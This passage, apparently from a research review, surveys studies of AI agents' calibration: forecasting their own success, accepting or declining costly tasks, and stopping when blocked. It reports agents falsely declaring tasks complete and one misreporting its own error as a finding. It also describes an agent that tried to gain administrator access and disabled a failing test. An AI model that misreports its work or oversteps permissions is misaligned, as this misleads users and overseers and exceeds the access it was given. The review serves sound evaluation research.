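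A second data set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out tasks in apps for email, shopping, music and payments. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so researchers do not have to interpret its wording. In 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents recorded "success" 76% of the time, ranging from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These models are much older than those in the customer-service data. The figure also leaves out runs that stopped without recording a status, and two kinds of agent software that record "success" whenever the agent finishes, whether or not it completed the task correctly.

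In AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% of those on the hardest. Their claims of success were not necessarily less reliable on easy tasks, because agents may have failed fewer of those tasks.

Asking another model to check the work helped little. Advani had five models judge customer-service conversations under several sets of instructions, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving them the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion, whatever the outcome. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's flags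 were false alarms.

### Websites that do not behave as expected

False declarations of success become much more common when websites behave unusually. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *StressWeb* on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, first in normal conditions and then with various disruptions. They instructed the agents to end with DONE when they had completed the task successfully, and with FAIL only when the task was impossible.

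Agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on the normal sites. The gap was widest when the researchers changed some buttons to need a double click. Agents then claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, and at that ratio at least four-fifths of the claims were false.

The ratio of claimed to actual successes depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the agents' judgment. An agent that claims success on 60% of tasks has a ratio of 1.5 if it solves 40% of them and 5 if it solves 12%. The instructions may also have encouraged false claims, since an unsure agent had no suitable way to say so.

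Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 tasks across seven websites, each once normally and once with a change to the site that a competent user could work around. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The changed site sent a message saying the return had succeeded, but the server had recorded nothing. The agent declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

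The table covers the runs on changed websites by the six agents that received the page as text.

| Agent | Runs declared finished | Success rate, all runs | Success rate, declared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99–100% | 45% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99–100% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99–100% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 65% | 32% | 45% |
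| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 65% | 28% | 42% |

For the Gemini and GPT agents, 54 to 85% of the runs they declared finished had failed. These agents declared nearly every run finished, so a declaration added almost no information beyond the agent's overall success rate. The Claude agents' declarations were more informative. Runs they declared finished were 13 or 14 percentage points more likely to have succeeded than their average run, and included nearly all of their successes. This does not necessarily reflect better self-assessment, since runs that reach the step or time limit before the agent finishes have usually failed.

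The 54 to 85% range comes from sites built to cause trouble, including some that sent false confirmations. On the normal sites, the Gemini and GPT agents succeeded on 33 to 72% of tasks. If they declared nearly every run finished there too, 28 to 67% of those declarations were wrong.

Yin and colleagues point out that an agent that declares a run finished is not always claiming success. They searched the agents' last reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "done", and found at least one in 77% of the failed runs that an agent had declared finished with a required change missing. The search is crude, but it suggests that most of these agents thought they had made the change.

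### Newer models and their own work

These experiments did not include the newest models, but Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on tasks from its own work, has published some related evidence. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of recognizing its own mistake.

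In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models that grade work can also favor their own, and greater ability may not remove this preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more advanced models favored their own work at least as much as less advanced ones did, and sometimes more. However, when Kaddour and colleagues compared models' reviews of their own patches with their reviews of another model's, both GPT and Gemini favored GPT's. Preferring one's own work is also different from overestimating its chance of passing a test.

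## Accepting or declining work when failure has a cost

A success forecast can help decide whether an agent should take on a task. If failing is worse than not trying, the agent should decline tasks it will probably fail, and forecasts that are too high will lead it to accept some of them.

Suppose a finished task earns a reward R, a failed one costs a penalty C, and declining earns and costs nothing. An agent with a chance p of success that accepts the task will earn, on average,

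pR − (1 − p)C

The expected payoff from accepting a task is positive when the probability of success, p, is greater than C/(R + C), where R is the reward for success and C is the penalty for failure. This value is the acceptance threshold. If the reward and the penalty are both $1, the threshold is 50%.

An agent that forecasts a 70% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, much like GPT-5.2-Codex in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, would accept a task with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. It expects to gain $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 per task, but on average it loses $0.65 − $0.35 = $0.30. The table shows how its choice changes with the penalty when the reward stays at $1.

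| Penalty | Threshold | Choice at a 70% forecast | Profit the agent expects | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 33% | accept | $0.55 | $0.03 |
| $1 | 50% | accept | $0.40 | −$0.30 |
| $2 | 67% | accept | $0.10 | −$0.95 |
| $3 | 75% | decline | $0 | $0 |

At a penalty of $0.50, the agent is right to accept even though its forecast is twice its success rate. At $3 it declines, as it would with an accurate forecast. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the break-even success rate lies between the true rate and the forecast, which happens here at penalties between about $0.54 and $2.33. Losses are largest near the top of that range, just before the agent starts to decline. At $2.30, it expects to gain one cent per task but loses about $1.15 on average.

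Most benchmarks give one point for a success and nothing for a failure or a refusal. Because failure carries no penalty, the threshold for attempting a task is zero, and an agent loses nothing by attempting everything. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* that such scoring doesn't account for whether an agent should have proceeded.

### Nine contracts in a row

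In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues made failure costly. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a Python function from BigCodeBench. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining was free. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and was told whether the code passed the tests. The earlier contracts, the model's code, the results and its running profit all stayed in its context.

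Each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable, because half came from tasks that every original model had solved and half from tasks that every original model had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The experiment used every pattern once, filling each place with a random task from the right group and never repeating a task within a sequence. All models received the same 512 sequences except GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the researchers had built the sequences. For those two models, the researchers replaced any task on which the new model's result differed from that of the original models.

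Because every order appears once, earlier results don't help predict whether the next contract is solvable. From them, a model could learn only that it fails about half of such contracts and which kinds of task it tends to fail.

The selection also left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. On each remaining task, the original models either all succeeded or all failed, so a model could do well by estimating how hard the task is for models in general, without assessing its own abilities.

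The instructions pushed the models toward caution from the start. They described some contracts as very challenging and told the models to decline any they were not confident of solving. They also told the models to watch for contracts they had accepted and then failed, since "this indicates that you were overconfident". Without this advice, a model might learn less from its failures. As in the experiment on single functions, the models could not use hidden reasoning before answering.

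### How choosing contracts earns a profit

Let s be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and u the share of unsolvable ones. Half of the contracts are of each kind, so the expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

½s − ½u = (s − u)/2

A model that accepts every contract has s = u = 1 and earns nothing on average, as does a model that declines every contract. Declining more contracts at random earns nothing either, because s and u fall together. A model with perfect foresight would accept all the solvable contracts and no others, earning $0.50 per contract.

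A model can increase its profit by declining more contracts, even if it gets no better at ranking them. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.70, and its forecasts follow one bell curve for solvable contracts and another for unsolvable ones. If it accepts 90% of all contracts, it takes about 96% of the solvable ones and 84% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of $0.06 per contract. If it raises its forecast threshold and accepts only half, it takes about 64% and 36%, and its profit rises to $0.14, the most it can earn with this ranking. To get closer to $0.50, it would have to get better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones.

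### Which models learned from failure

The models responded very differently to their results. GPT-4.1 barely changed over the nine contracts. Its average forecast and acceptance rate stayed high, its AUROC rose only slightly, and its profit stayed close to zero.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, the same rate as a model with perfect foresight. As in the invented example, its profit rose although its AUROC did not improve. Its average forecast also fell, but by much less than its acceptance rate.

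The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits the most, with only slight gains in AUROC. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and AUROC fell in several smaller models. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. With 256 solvable and 256 unsolvable contracts at each position, luck could raise or lower a measured profit by about four cents, so small differences between models are not reliable.

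Barkan and colleagues interpret the steep fall in acceptances as risk aversion, which means turning down a gamble that would be profitable on average because it might lose money. The workshop version of the paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributes the improved results of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to increased risk aversion. Risk aversion lowers average profit when forecasts are accurate, but here it raised profit because the forecasts were too high. If a model's forecasts are all 20 points too high, accepting only contracts with a forecast of at least 70% means accepting only those with a true chance of success of at least 50%.

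An operator who knows how overconfident a model is could require a higher forecast of success before the model accepts a task, without the model having to learn anything. If the model instead learned to be more cautious on all tasks, it would turn down profitable work where its forecasts were accurate.

Barkan and colleagues point out that predicting its own success more accurately would also make a misused or misaligned agent more effective. For example, an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid actions that are likely to fail and expose it.

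### From contracts to real work

The contracts gave the models unusually good conditions for learning because each result was immediate and unambiguous. In real software work, people may not discover a fault until weeks after they accept a patch, and by then the agent could have taken on many similar tasks. The agent may also start each job with no record of previous ones unless someone supplies it.

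In the experiment, the models saw results only for the contracts they accepted. A model that grew too cautious would get less and less evidence about its ability and would never find out that it could have solved the contracts it declined. This matters little over nine contracts, but an agent that worked for months could remain too cautious.

The contracts were also similar to one another. Failing to write one Python function is reasonable evidence that an agent may fail at the next, but weaker evidence that it may fail to repair code in a large repository or make a booking on a website. The setup was artificial too, because exactly half the tasks were solvable and the size of the reward and penalty never changed.

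Declining was free in the experiment, but in practice someone else has to do the work or it goes undone. If declining costs D, an agent should accept whenever its expected profit exceeds −D, so the threshold falls to (C − D)/(R + C). If R and C are both $1 and D is $0.40, the threshold is 30%. The agent that succeeds 35% of the time should accept, because it loses an average of $0.30 per task by trying and $0.40 by declining. Computing and reviewing costs raise the threshold, since an agent that accepts a task incurs them whether or not it succeeds.

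### Bids for repository repairs

Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with longer tasks. The closest later test comes from Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*. They asked six models for their chance of completing each of 93 repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and for the number of tokens they would use. The models did not decide which repairs to accept. Instead, the researchers calculated the lowest payment at which each model should take the job:

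lowest payment = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

A model's minimum payment is found by solving the acceptance rule for the reward, with a $2 penalty for failure and the cost of tokens added. The researchers then drew payments at random between $0 and $1, and a model took the job if the payment was at least its minimum. Even at the highest payment, a model had to forecast at least a 67% chance of success, or 2/(1 + 2), to take the job, before token costs.

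| Model | Average forecast | Success rate | Share of offers taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 22% |

All six models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but the share of offers they accepted ranged from 5% to 85%. This wide range came from differences in their forecasts rather than the small differences in their ability.

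Five of the six were underconfident, by 2 to 17 points. This fits the objection that hard benchmarks cause overconfidence, since easier tasks should then produce underconfidence, though the earlier experiments on advance forecasts had not shown this. But the result depends on how the agents worked. The forecasts were for "one attempt", while the success rates came from agents that could run tests and revise their code repeatedly. In simpler software, where a model submitted a patch without running anything, GPT-5.2 solved 24 of 50 tasks (48%) even with a second try. When it could test and revise, it solved 37 of the same 50 (74%). Its average forecast of 63% would have been too high for the simpler software and too low for the software that allowed testing.

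Underconfidence also costs money. Leaving out token costs, a model with an 81% success rate that forecast 81% for every task would earn about $0.11 per offer. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006, because it forecast low and turned down nearly all of the work. A model with an 81% success rate that always forecast 93%, Gemini's average, would earn about $0.06, because it would take jobs that pay too little for the risk. Fradkin and Krishnan report $0.303 for Gemini, the highest of the six, but that figure is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty on the 19% of tasks it failed.

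A model that knew exactly which repairs it would complete could earn about $0.40 per offer before token costs. If it knew only its overall success rate, it would earn about a quarter of that, and earning the rest would require distinguishing the repairs it would complete from those it would fail.

Fradkin and Krishnan also gave the models a summary of their record on the other tasks, including their success rate and how far their forecasts had been off. The average forecast rose from 73% to 81%, close to the success rate of 79%, and ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Average profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082, though the $0.085 includes the doubtful figure for Gemini. The forecasts still had a slightly worse Brier score than forecasting the success rate for every task. As with the contracts, a record of past results corrected the average forecast more than it improved predictions of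 which tasks the models would fail.

### When agents compete for the same task

If several agents bid for one task, the work tends to go to the most overconfident one. Fradkin and Krishnan had their six models compete for 50 repairs. The models solved 29 in the first run and 23 in a repeat, a drop the researchers attribute mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly. When GPT-5.2-pro assigned the repairs and there was no auction, the models solved 27. The six-task difference between the two auction runs, which used the same setup, also shows how little a single run of 50 tasks can establish.

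*Agora* (2026) found the same problem in auctions for steps of a reasoning task. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, an auction based on the models' uncorrected confidence scored 4.0% below a single model, while one based on corrected confidence scored 2.0% above it.

An agent that delegates work can also trust another model too much. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average, but rarely turned down help from a specialist model weaker than themselves. On one set of astronomy questions, they would have done better answering alone.

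A longer simulation suggests that agents earn more when they assess their own abilities accurately. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) had language models compete in a simulated market for freelance work. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or trained to improve its skills. Agents whose reasoning included an assessment of their own skills tended to earn more. In the main runs, however, the software generated the quality of the work from a hidden skill score, so the agents did not have to judge their ability at a real task. Most runs also paid a flat fee, so bad work damaged an agent's reputation but did not reduce its pay for that job.

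### Raising the penalty

As the penalty for failure grows, an agent should decline more often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using single questions instead of agent tasks. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the condition. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined at any penalty.

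Wang and colleagues then themselves applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. But every score was still negative, while declining every question would have scored zero. The acceptance rule cannot prevent losses if the forecasts it uses are too high.

Older models declined more often when wrong answers were penalized, but not often enough. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on graduate-level science questions. In one condition, a wrong answer lost a point and a right answer earned nothing, so answering could never improve the score. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the questions. They also declined up to 6% in conditions where even a random guess would have gained points on average.

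Barkan and colleagues showed their models a record of earlier losses, which neither of these studies did. This may be one reason why Barkan's models declined work more readily.

### Tasks that cannot be finished

Some tasks are impossible for any agent, and declining these should be easier than judging one's own ability. *CURA* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary computer software. The system checks whether a task is feasible before starting it. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. A correct refusal took very little work, while each miss led to a full failed attempt. On 14 tasks, the check used all 20 of its turns without deciding and let the task go ahead.

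The system failed 71 of 361 tasks, and at most seven of those could be impossible tasks that the check had missed. In 64 of the 71, the agent ended by claiming that it had completed the task.

A task can also become impossible after work has begun. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on reasons to stop that appear during the run as well as those present at the start. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put twelve kinds of realistic obstacle into otherwise solvable coding repairs. For each attempt, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence that it could not continue without outside help. The agents usually had this evidence within a few steps but rarely acted on it. They kept trying, attempted unwanted workarounds or claimed success without evidence.

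At that point the chance of success without help is close to zero, so even a small drawback to continuing is reason enough to stop, and the agent doesn't need a finely calibrated forecast to decide. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for asking for help, the share of attempts that ran out of budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. For models that ignored the tool, an external monitor nearly tripled the success rate once the obstacle was gone. When agents asked for help, they reliably named the obstacle but often left out how much of the repair was done and whether they had checked it, so whoever took over would have to find out.

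## Whether the stated probability guides what the agent does

A model can be overconfident in the number it states, in the choices it makes, or in both. When offered the contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept forecasting too high but learned to accept only about half of them, so its choices were better calibrated than its numbers. GPT-5-nano showed the opposite pattern on the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. According to figures from Wang and colleagues, its stated confidence averaged 51%. Yet when the penalty for a wrong answer was at least ten times the reward for a right one, it still answered about four-fifths or more of the questions, as if it were over 90% sure.

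A model's internal activity can also carry information about its chances of success that neither its stated probabilities nor its choices reflect. An inflated forecast therefore doesn't determine how an agent will behave, and correcting the forecast may not change the behavior.

### Working back from choices to preferences

Barkan and colleagues used the contracts to test whether models act on the numbers they state. For each model, they grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, from −$8 to $8. In each group, they looked for the forecast cut-off that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

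A cut-off also reveals how the model trades gains against losses. When its forecast is exactly at the cut-off p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If u(w) is the value the model places on a total profit of w dollars, then

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Only relative values matter, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and worked outward one dollar at a time. If the cut-off is 70% at every level of profit, the equation at w = 0 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 = −2.33, so losing a dollar lowers utility 2.33 times as much as winning one raises it. At w = 1, it gives u(2) = 1/0.7 = 1.43, so the second dollar adds 0.43 times as much utility as the first.

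A model that maximized only average profit would value every dollar equally and use a cut-off of 50%. A higher cut-off indicates risk aversion, which all the models showed at every level of profit. Most were about equally risk averse at profits of −$2 and above and less risk averse below that, which loosely resembles people's greater willingness to gamble when they are losing.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions are approximately rational given their stated forecasts. They require the value u to rise with profit, but the equation ensures this for any cut-off between 0 and 100%, because it makes each dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the one before, and that ratio is then positive. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the cut-offs fit the decisions, and even a good fit can be weak evidence. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a cut-off of zero predicts 95% of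 its decisions. The reported average also gives every profit level equal weight, although only two of the 512 sequences allow a model to reach $8 before its last contract, and some cut-off will fit almost any one or two decisions. The evidence is stronger for models like Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half of the contracts, because always predicting "accept" would be wrong about half the time.

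The finding of risk aversion depends on the model stating the probability of success it expects. If its choices reflect an expectation 20 points lower than the stated probability, a cut-off of 70% on the stated probability is a cut-off of 50% on the expectation, and the model isn't risk averse. The contract data cannot distinguish a risk-averse model that states the probability it expects from a risk-neutral model that states a higher one.

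The reply format is a further problem, because the model had to give its likelihood of success and then its decision, YES or NO, on a single line. Language models produce each word from the text before it, so the number could affect the decision that followed. It may have guided the decision as a forecast, or the model may just have avoided writing "YES" after "30%". An agent that starts work without being asked for a forecast has no stated number to be consistent with.

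Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not match a "true confidence" behind the decisions, though they take the close fit between reports and decisions as evidence that the reports are reliable. A stronger test would get the forecast from one copy of the model and the decision from another, or change the forecast before the model decides.

### When mistakes become more expensive

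The contracts always paid or cost $1, so they can't show whether a model requires better odds when the loss from failure is larger. Wang and colleagues' exam questions can test this because the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. By the acceptance rule, a model should be at least 9% sure before answering at the lowest penalty, 50% at a penalty of 1 point, 91% at 10 and 99% at 100. The ten models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed over this range.

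The models' stable confidence is appropriate, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right, but their choices should have changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, the share of choices consistent with the model's stated confidence ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's higher share may reflect its high stated confidence, which averaged 85%, rather than better use of that confidence, because answering is more often the consistent choice when stated confidence is higher. A model that always stated 100% and always answered would get a perfect score on this measure.

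The prompt may have encouraged answering, because it included the instruction "Provide your best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. A second version included instructions to use confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if not confident enough. This made almost no difference, so a lack of instructions is unlikely to explain the models' tendency to answer.

The models may have failed to work out the cut-off, which neither prompt gave them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this explanation. When researchers told four models what level of confidence to require before answering, all four adjusted how often they abstained, some more than others. In an earlier phase of the same study, the models had abstained on 27% to 82% of questions, so models do not always answer.

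The same study used steering, which here meant altering the models' internal activity along a direction linked to confidence while they ran. This changed how often the models abstained. About 67% of the effect came through changes in confidence, and 26% through changes in how readily the models abstained at a given level of confidence. This is better evidence that confidence guides choices than a correlation would be, but confidence here was mainly measured from the models' output probabilities. Stated confidence separately helped to predict abstention, although it was worse at identifying correct answers.

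### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) collected each model's confidence rating and its choice in separate replies. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told that a choice would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for the decision averaged 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness.

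Ratings would predict a model's decisions somewhat better than its correctness even if they measured only the chance of being right. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran therefore compared the ratings with the model's output probability for the option it chose. In the four models that didn't use extended reasoning, this probability predicted decisions and correctness about equally well.

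Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that the output probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). The ratings therefore seem to partly reflect whether the model will stand by its answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

This argument assumes that the output probability captures nearly all of the model's evidence about correctness. The assumption is plausible for the models without extended reasoning, where output probability had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. It is less plausible for reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. The gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness still appeared in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set.

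Kumaran's result supports the view that stated confidence is connected to behavior, since the models gave their ratings before they had any decision to be consistent with. It doesn't show that the rating causes the decision, and Kumaran proposes that both come from a shared internal state. The result also means that the rating partly reflects something other than the probability of success, which is how users may read it. Kumaran's experiments used single questions, but if the same is true of agents, a coding agent that has settled on a patch might forecast success mainly because it is about to submit the patch. That could help explain why some working agents become more confident on attempts that fail.

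The three experiments differ in what the model chooses and when it gives its number.

| Experiment | Choice | When the model states its confidence | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Accept or decline a coding task | Just before the choice, in the same reply | Always $1 |
| Varied penalties | Answer a question or abstain | Together with the answer | 0.1 to 100 points |
| Two-stage questions | Show an existing answer or withhold it | Before any mention of the choice | None stated |

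The results of these experiments are mostly compatible. With fixed stakes, models tend to accept work or stand by answers when their stated confidence is high, and to decline or withhold when it is low. They don't reliably raise the confidence they require as the penalty for mistakes grows. Models offered contracts also got a separate yes-or-no decision, explicit advice to decline, and news of their earlier failures, all of which made declining easier. An operator who expects an agent to be more careful when the stakes rise is therefore relying on the ability these experiments support least.

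### What the model's internal activity contains

Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a model's activity. Just after the model had answered, but before it was asked whether to show the answer, one probe predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared only once the model had an answer.

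Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether a model works out its stated confidence when asked for it, or forms a judgment while answering and retrieves it later. In Gemma 3 27B, the evidence favors the second account. When the researchers took the internal activity from just after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same point after a high-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer had not changed.

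They also blocked the final position in the prompt, where the model produces the number, from drawing directly on the question and answer. This had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position. Blocking its access to the position just after the answer changed the number in about 21% of cases, compared with 10%. The stored judgment also reflects more than the probability of the answer's words. Several measures of word probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity just after the answer explained 38%.

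A mechanism that judges a finished answer can't produce the forecast an agent makes before starting a task, because there is no answer yet. Altering Gemma's activity just before it began to answer had no effect on the confidence it later stated. A model probably produces forecasts and after-the-fact estimates in different ways, even though both are percentages.

Some information about whether a model will succeed exists before it produces any output. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activity of models that had read a mathematics or programming problem but not yet begun to answer. On programming problems, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two small Qwen coding models and about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B. Much of this information is in the wording of the problem, since a formula based on word frequencies reached 0.86 and 0.84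 for the two Qwen models and did slightly better than the probe for a third model.

*No Answer Needed* found that probes were better than the models' stated confidence at predicting correct answers, a comparison Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't make. For the models without extended reasoning in Kumaran's experiments, output probabilities were also more informative than the numbers the models stated. On single questions, then, part of the weakness of stated confidence comes from how the model turns the information it has into a number.

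The probe may predict success less well on long tasks. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer on mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract. But the longer a model works before it answers, the more the outcome may depend on steps it has not yet taken, and an agent's task involves many such steps.

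For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no information in the model's internal activity about which attempts at the same coding task would succeed. They took readings at four depths in the network after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. Their method did detect a signal they had planted to give away the outcome, so a faulty method is unlikely to explain the result. A signal could still exist in a form that simple formulas miss, or appear later in the attempt.

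*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tests later stages with a probe that uses a coding agent's internal activity, averaged over all of its actions except the final submission. Because this covers nearly the whole attempt, the probe's output is closer to a review of the work than to a forecast. With one prediction per attempt, the probe can also score well by identifying easy tasks.

A successful probe shows only that researchers can extract the information. Kumaran and colleagues could predict stated confidence from activity at several positions where altering the activity did not change that confidence. An agent may therefore contain a better forecast than the one it states but not use it to make decisions.

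### Stopping when the evidence is in

Deciding whether to continue is a harder test than accepting a contract, because an agent must decide again after every step, usually without being asked. In one of the blocked coding repairs that Chen and colleagues studied, the source files were read-only and belonged to the administrator account. By the fifth step, Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen its edit fail, checked who owned the files, and failed to change their permissions. It kept trying to write to the files, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out.

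Researchers ran eight models on tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove. In 98.6% of runs, the agent's steps produced enough evidence of the obstacle, on average by about the eighth step. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps of that point. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected, such as guessing an administrator's password, came after that point.

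The tool for requesting help cut the number of later calls from 39 to 17.5 without changing how soon the evidence appeared. The agents had the same reasons to stop with or without it, so what they did depended heavily on the options they had. They could already end a run by reporting unverified work, but the new tool came with instructions to hand over problems of this kind. It also led agents to stop too soon in ten runs, which ended in a request for help and no repair when trying again would have cleared a temporary fault. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

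Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to decide when the evidence was sufficient, and didn't ask the agents how likely they were to succeed. The agents may have failed to recognize that they were stuck, or recognized it and carried on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these possibilities by asking agents for their judgments. The agents had up to eight actions to answer questions that required combining two facts. The researchers could make the agents' search tool fail, in which case it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question.

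After each result, the researchers asked their questions in a copy of the conversation, so that asking could not affect the agent's behavior. The agents judged 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest until their budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, because it could often recall the answer from its training.

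Of the experiments covered here, one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an agent's success forecasts guide its actions, and in two small models they mostly did not. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked for two forecasts, one for continuing to search and one for answering immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points (5%) where its own forecasts favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443 (11%). A third model, Qwen3-8B, overestimated the value of continuing, which may explain some of its persistence.

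The search-agent experiment differs from the contract experiment in a way that could explain the opposite result. The models offered contracts chose just after writing their forecasts, whereas the search agents' forecasts existed only on copies that the agents never saw. However, showing an agent its own judgments may not be enough to change what it does. In another condition, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's judgments and a running count of useless results to the conversation, and told it to weigh continuing against answering. The three small models they tested still did not stop in response to the count.

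The original instructions did not mention the action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as a failure, so continuing to search may have seemed reasonable. Once the instructions stated both, the small models did answer, but mostly with their last permitted action. Doubling the limit to 16 moved the answers to the sixteenth action without improving success, so the agents were responding to the limit rather than to the evidence they had found.

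Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without any prompting, it was somewhat more likely to answer after a longer run of failures, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by taking the decision away from the agent. After the agent judged five consecutive results useless, the software allowed it only to answer. This raised the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open-weight models by 3 to 10 percentage points, averaged over working, failing and recovering tools. Wang and colleagues had done much the same for exam questions by applying the correct cut-off to the models' stated confidence. In both cases, the models' judgments were useful once something other than the model acted on them. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of five for tools that recovered after at most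 three failures. When recovery took longer, the rule could force an answer just before the search tool began to work again.

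## Why the forecasts run high, and what brings them down

Agents could be overconfident for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A simple formula can correct an agent that habitually gives high numbers, but an agent that lacks information about what the grader requires has to be given that information. The table lists six explanations, what each predicts, and whether researchers have tested it on agents.

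| Explanation | Prediction | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|
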